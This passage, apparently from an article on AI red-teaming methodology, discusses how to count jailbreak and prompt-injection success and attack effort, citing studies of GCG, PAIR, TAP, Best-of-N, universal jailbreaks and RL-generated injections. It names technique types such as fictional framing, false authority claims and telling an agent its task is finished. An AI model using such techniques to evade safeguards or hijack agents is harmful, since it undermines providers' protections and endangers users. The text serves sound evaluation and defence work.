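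Luo and Han point out that papers use "attack success rate" for several quantities, including the share of attempts that succeed and the share of requests that at least one attempt breaks. Suppose 100 requests get ten attempts each and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 5%, but the attack may have broken between 5 and 50 requests.

### Counting computation or calls to the target

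Attempts are a poor unit for comparing attacks, because one step of GCG can take over a hundred passes through the model, while one try of a ready-made template takes a single pass. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore plots the share of requests broken against the computation spent so far, measured as the total arithmetic operations performed by the target, the judge and any model that writes the attacks. A pass through a model takes roughly 2 × its number of parameters × the number of tokens operations.

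They ran GCG, PAIR and a set of eight templates against ten models, with up to ten steps per request. The table shows the share of 200 HarmBench requests that each attack broke, followed by the average computation per request, in trillions of operations, at which it had broken half of them. Tulu 3 appears at three successive stages of its training. SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training.

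| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, first stage | 31%, never | 42%, never | 50%, 52 |
| Tulu 3, second stage | 52%, 521 | 75%, 80 | 67%, 41 |
| Tulu 3, final | 54%, 504 | 79%, 72 | 90%, 26 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36%, never | 98%, 31 | 86%, 21 |
| Qwen3-4B SafeRL | 67%, 189 | 75%, 45 | 83%, 25 |

The safety training made Qwen3-4B more robust against PAIR and less robust against GCG. Even with PAIR alone, the ordinary model resisted better at low computation and the safety-trained model, SafeRL, resisted better at high computation. An evaluator who reported one attack at one budget could therefore have found either model more robust. Averaging over requests also hides large differences between categories. On SafeRL, template attacks needed about five times as much computation to break half of the harassment requests as to break half of the cybercrime requests.

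In this table, "never" means "not within ten steps". Ehghaghi and colleagues let GCG try 128 swaps at each step, which in total is 1/200 of its standard effort. Their GCG results may therefore contain a large search error, and they acknowledge that attacks adapted to each defence would probably do better.

The computation an attack needs depends on the model's size as well as its robustness. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to succeed on half of the requests against the largest Qwen2.5 model tested as against the smallest. But the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as much computation, and most of the increase would have occurred even if the two models were equally robust.

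The absolute amounts are doubtful too. By the paper's own formula, one call to its judge, which has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens, takes about 32 trillion operations. On seven of nine models, that is more than the total reported for the templates to break half of the requests. The ranking of the models is safer to use than the exact figures.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, object to using computation as the main unit of attack effort. Outsiders can't calculate it for a closed model, and it adds together resources that an attacker can't exchange for one another. An attacker can rent more processors to write prompts, but each extra call to the target risks a rate limit or a ban. They therefore give every attack the same number of calls to the target and count calls to the attacker's own model separately.

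They compared eleven attacks this way, with up to 100 target calls per request. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, which uses a language model to write several rewordings and drops the unpromising ones, broke 60.5% of the 200 requests within five calls. Best-of-N, which keeps submitting randomly altered versions of the request, broke 43.5%, or 34 fewer requests. After 100 calls Best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0% against 91.5%. That is a difference of only nine requests, and some of that lead could come from false alarms, since an automated judge checks up to 100 answers per request.

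Testing with one attack isn't enough, even at an equal budget, because which model looks more robust can depend on the attack. With 100 calls each, Best-of-N broke 71.0% of requests on gpt-oss-120b and 54.5% on GPT-4o, while TAP broke 22.5% on gpt-oss-120b and 85.0% on GPT-4o.

Counting only target calls can also understate effort. The ReNeLLM attack had the best average result, 98.7%, and needed only 3.9 target calls per request, but it may rewrite a prompt many times with its own model before submitting it. The low call count is an advantage on a closed service, where each call can alert the provider. For someone who has the model's weights but limited computing power, the rewriting may take too much computation. Evaluators should report target calls alongside the other resources the attacker used, because no single unit suits every threat model.

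### What it means that a model held

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, measured attack effort in money. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as reusable attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain. The domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 requests each.

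Each attack was a combination of components from a set of 67, such as a fictional framing, a false claim of authority or an encoding. A program generated 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) chose another 500. Each attack was first tried on eight requests per domain, and only attacks that worked on at least half of them went on to larger tests.

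| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The last two models withstood 1,500 attacks that Timm and colleagues had prepared in advance. Apart from an optional scripted follow-up, these attacks did not adapt to the target's answers. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that search against a live target because running them for every model and request would have cost too much. An attacker doesn't have this problem because they can spend their whole budget on one model. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the result is "not a certificate of safety".

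The 75% threshold also affects the result. An attack that works on half of the requests doesn't count, although it would be useful to many attackers. In a check on 600 answers, the automated graders missed 23.6% of those that people judged to be successful jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail to qualify. Timm and colleagues accept that they may have missed jailbreaks, but argue that this doesn't change the order of the models. That seems right for the comparison between hundreds of jailbreaks and none, but it makes a count of none weaker evidence that a model is safe.

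The $14,200 figure comes from the rule of three and estimates the average cost of random search with FAR.AI's tools if universal jailbreaks are as common as the failures allow. Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend, which is too strong, because an attacker facing that average cost would have about one chance in four of succeeding for under $4,300. Grok and Gemini have the same figure in biology, where random search also found no universal jailbreak, so the figure is a shared cap and doesn't measure each model's strength.

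Even the reported cost of a successful attack depends heavily on how it is calculated. The announcement gives $24 per jailbreak for Grok's cyber safeguards, dividing the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found. The technical report also gives $206 for the same model and domain. This figure is higher because the attacker has to confirm that a jailbreak is reliable and gets less credit for near-duplicates. Both figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

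### Thousands of successes from a few tricks

An attack can also use a large budget to find the same weakness repeatedly. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two tools that use reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

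They then trained one copy of the model to resist each collection and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks. The strongest attack hijacked 47.5% of tasks for the copy trained on the larger collection and 27.5% for the other copy.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that this is 19 tasks against 11, out of 40 the researchers had picked because simple attacks already broke them. The larger collection also gave the weaker defence in two of three further comparisons, but all three differences were only one or two tasks. The experiment shows that more successes don't guarantee a better defence, but it is weak evidence that they make the defence worse.

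The evidence of duplication is more direct. He, Wang and colleagues had a language model describe the trick behind each successful injection, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. An algorithm reduced these descriptions to a small set of basic techniques, and another model rated, from 0 to 1, how well the set explained injections from an unfamiliar attack. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising early in its run. Both tools had incentives to vary their output, but these measured wording, which can change while the trick stays the same.

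Their own tool earns an extra reward when a working injection uses a technique its collection doesn't yet cover, and it scored about 0.60. The scores depend on a language model's judgement of which techniques are the same, so the gap between 0.20 and 0.60 is more informative than either number.

Duplicates matter for failed attacks too. If 300 failed attempts are rewordings of one trick, the 1% limit applies to that trick.

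Timm and colleagues discount duplicate jailbreaks. When all jailbreaks are weighted equally, they divide the square of the number of jailbreaks by the sum of the overlaps over all ordered pairs, including each jailbreak's overlap of 1 with itself. Overlap is the share of components two jailbreaks have in common. Ten jailbreaks with no overlap count as ten, and ten identical ones count as one. If every two different jailbreaks overlap by half, the result is 100 / (10 + 90 × 0.5), or about 1.8. Shared components are only a rough guide to shared weaknesses, but reporting "ten jailbreaks, equivalent to about two" is much more honest than reporting ten.

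### Do expensive weaknesses count?

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a weakness matters in practice only if exploiting it is worth the effort to the attacker. They take this idea from traditional computer security, which rates a system by the work needed to break it. On this view, a defence that makes an attack take a hundred times more work has achieved a great deal, even if the attack still works.

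Evidence from human testers gives this argument some support. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported for the UK AI Security Institute that the time testers needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. They still broke every system, so the success rate alone would have shown no improvement.

Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computing power than anyone has, as in cryptography. But they don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of GPUs can defeat it in 24 hours, since that is an ordinary expense.

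Attacks also get cheaper while the model stays the same. Timm and colleagues calculate that an attacker who fully tests every candidate pays a median of $3,300 across the five domains to break Gemini 3.1 Pro. Trying each candidate on eight requests first lowers this to $393. He, Wen and colleagues combined two inexpensive techniques from earlier attacks and added a step in which the attacker's own model rewords the request to sound less harmful. The combined attack succeeded on 85% of requests within 20 calls to GPT-5.

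The disagreement is partly about which question to answer. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know what likely attackers have the resources to do, whereas one successful attack, however much effort it took, is enough to disprove a claim that a defence stops all attacks.

The release decision depends heavily on whether attackers can reuse an attack. If 1,000 people share a universal jailbreak that cost $14,200 to find, the search costs $14.20 or less per use. The provider may block the jailbreak once it spreads, and attackers would then have to pay for another search. A prompt injection that needs a new search for every victim stays expensive, so the cost of searching protects people better.

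The evaluator should count every confirmed weakness and report how much effort the attack took, along with the date and the kind of attacker assumed. Readers can then apply their own limit on effort. If the evaluator leaves out weaknesses that took a lot of effort to exploit, readers can't add them back when those attacks become easier.

### A model results statement

The following statement describes an invented test of an image classifier. It is short enough for a paper's main text and includes what a reader needs to judge the attack's search.

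| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Any wrong answer counts. The attacker has the model's parameters, knows the defence and may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. |
| Test inputs | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, chosen at random. The model classifies 880 correctly before any attack. |
| Attacks | AutoAttack, and PGD with a margin loss against each wrong class, adapted to the defence. |
| Budget | AutoAttack's standard settings. For PGD, up to 9 classes × 10 restarts × 200 steps, or 18,000 steps per image. In total, 60 GPU-hours and four days of one researcher's time. |
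| Convergence | Doubling the PGD steps broke 2 more images, which the result includes. Doubling them again broke none, and neither did doubling the restarts. |
| Planted weaknesses | The adapted attack found 487 of 500 planted examples (97%). Random sampling found 20 (4%). |
| Validity | A separate script confirmed that every successful image is within the limit and fools the unmodified model. |
| Worst case per image | 455 images survived AutoAttack, 438 survived PGD and 430 survived both. Robust accuracy is at most 43.0% on these images, and the attack success rate is 450 of 880, or 51.1% per image. |

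For a language model, the threat model specifies which text the attacker controls and whether they can see scores or only answers. The budget lists attempts per request, sampled answers per prompt, calls to the target and to the attacker's model, money, and human hours. The statement also includes the judge's error rate on answers from the same test and the number of distinct techniques among the successes. A curve of success rate against budget is better than a single figure because it shows whether the rate was still rising when the test ended. If nobody has built a planted-weakness test for the system, the statement should include that fact.

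A reviewer can then ask:

- Is the success rate per attempt or per target, and how many attempts did each target get?
- Did the attack stop because more effort no longer helped, or because the budget ran out?
- Did the evaluator omit an attack because it was too expensive to run on every input? Would it also be too expensive for someone with a single target?
- If the report ranks models, did each face equally well-tuned attacks with the same budget, and does the order change at a larger one?
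- How many different techniques did the attackers try, and how many of the successes are variations on one?
- What counted as a break, and how many partial successes fell below that threshold?
- With this many attempts, how often would the judge report a success against a model that never gave a harmful answer?
- Who designed the attack, how long did they work on it, and did they have any reason to want it to fail?
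- Are the code, the saved attack inputs and the exact model version available, so that another team can continue the search from where this one stopped?
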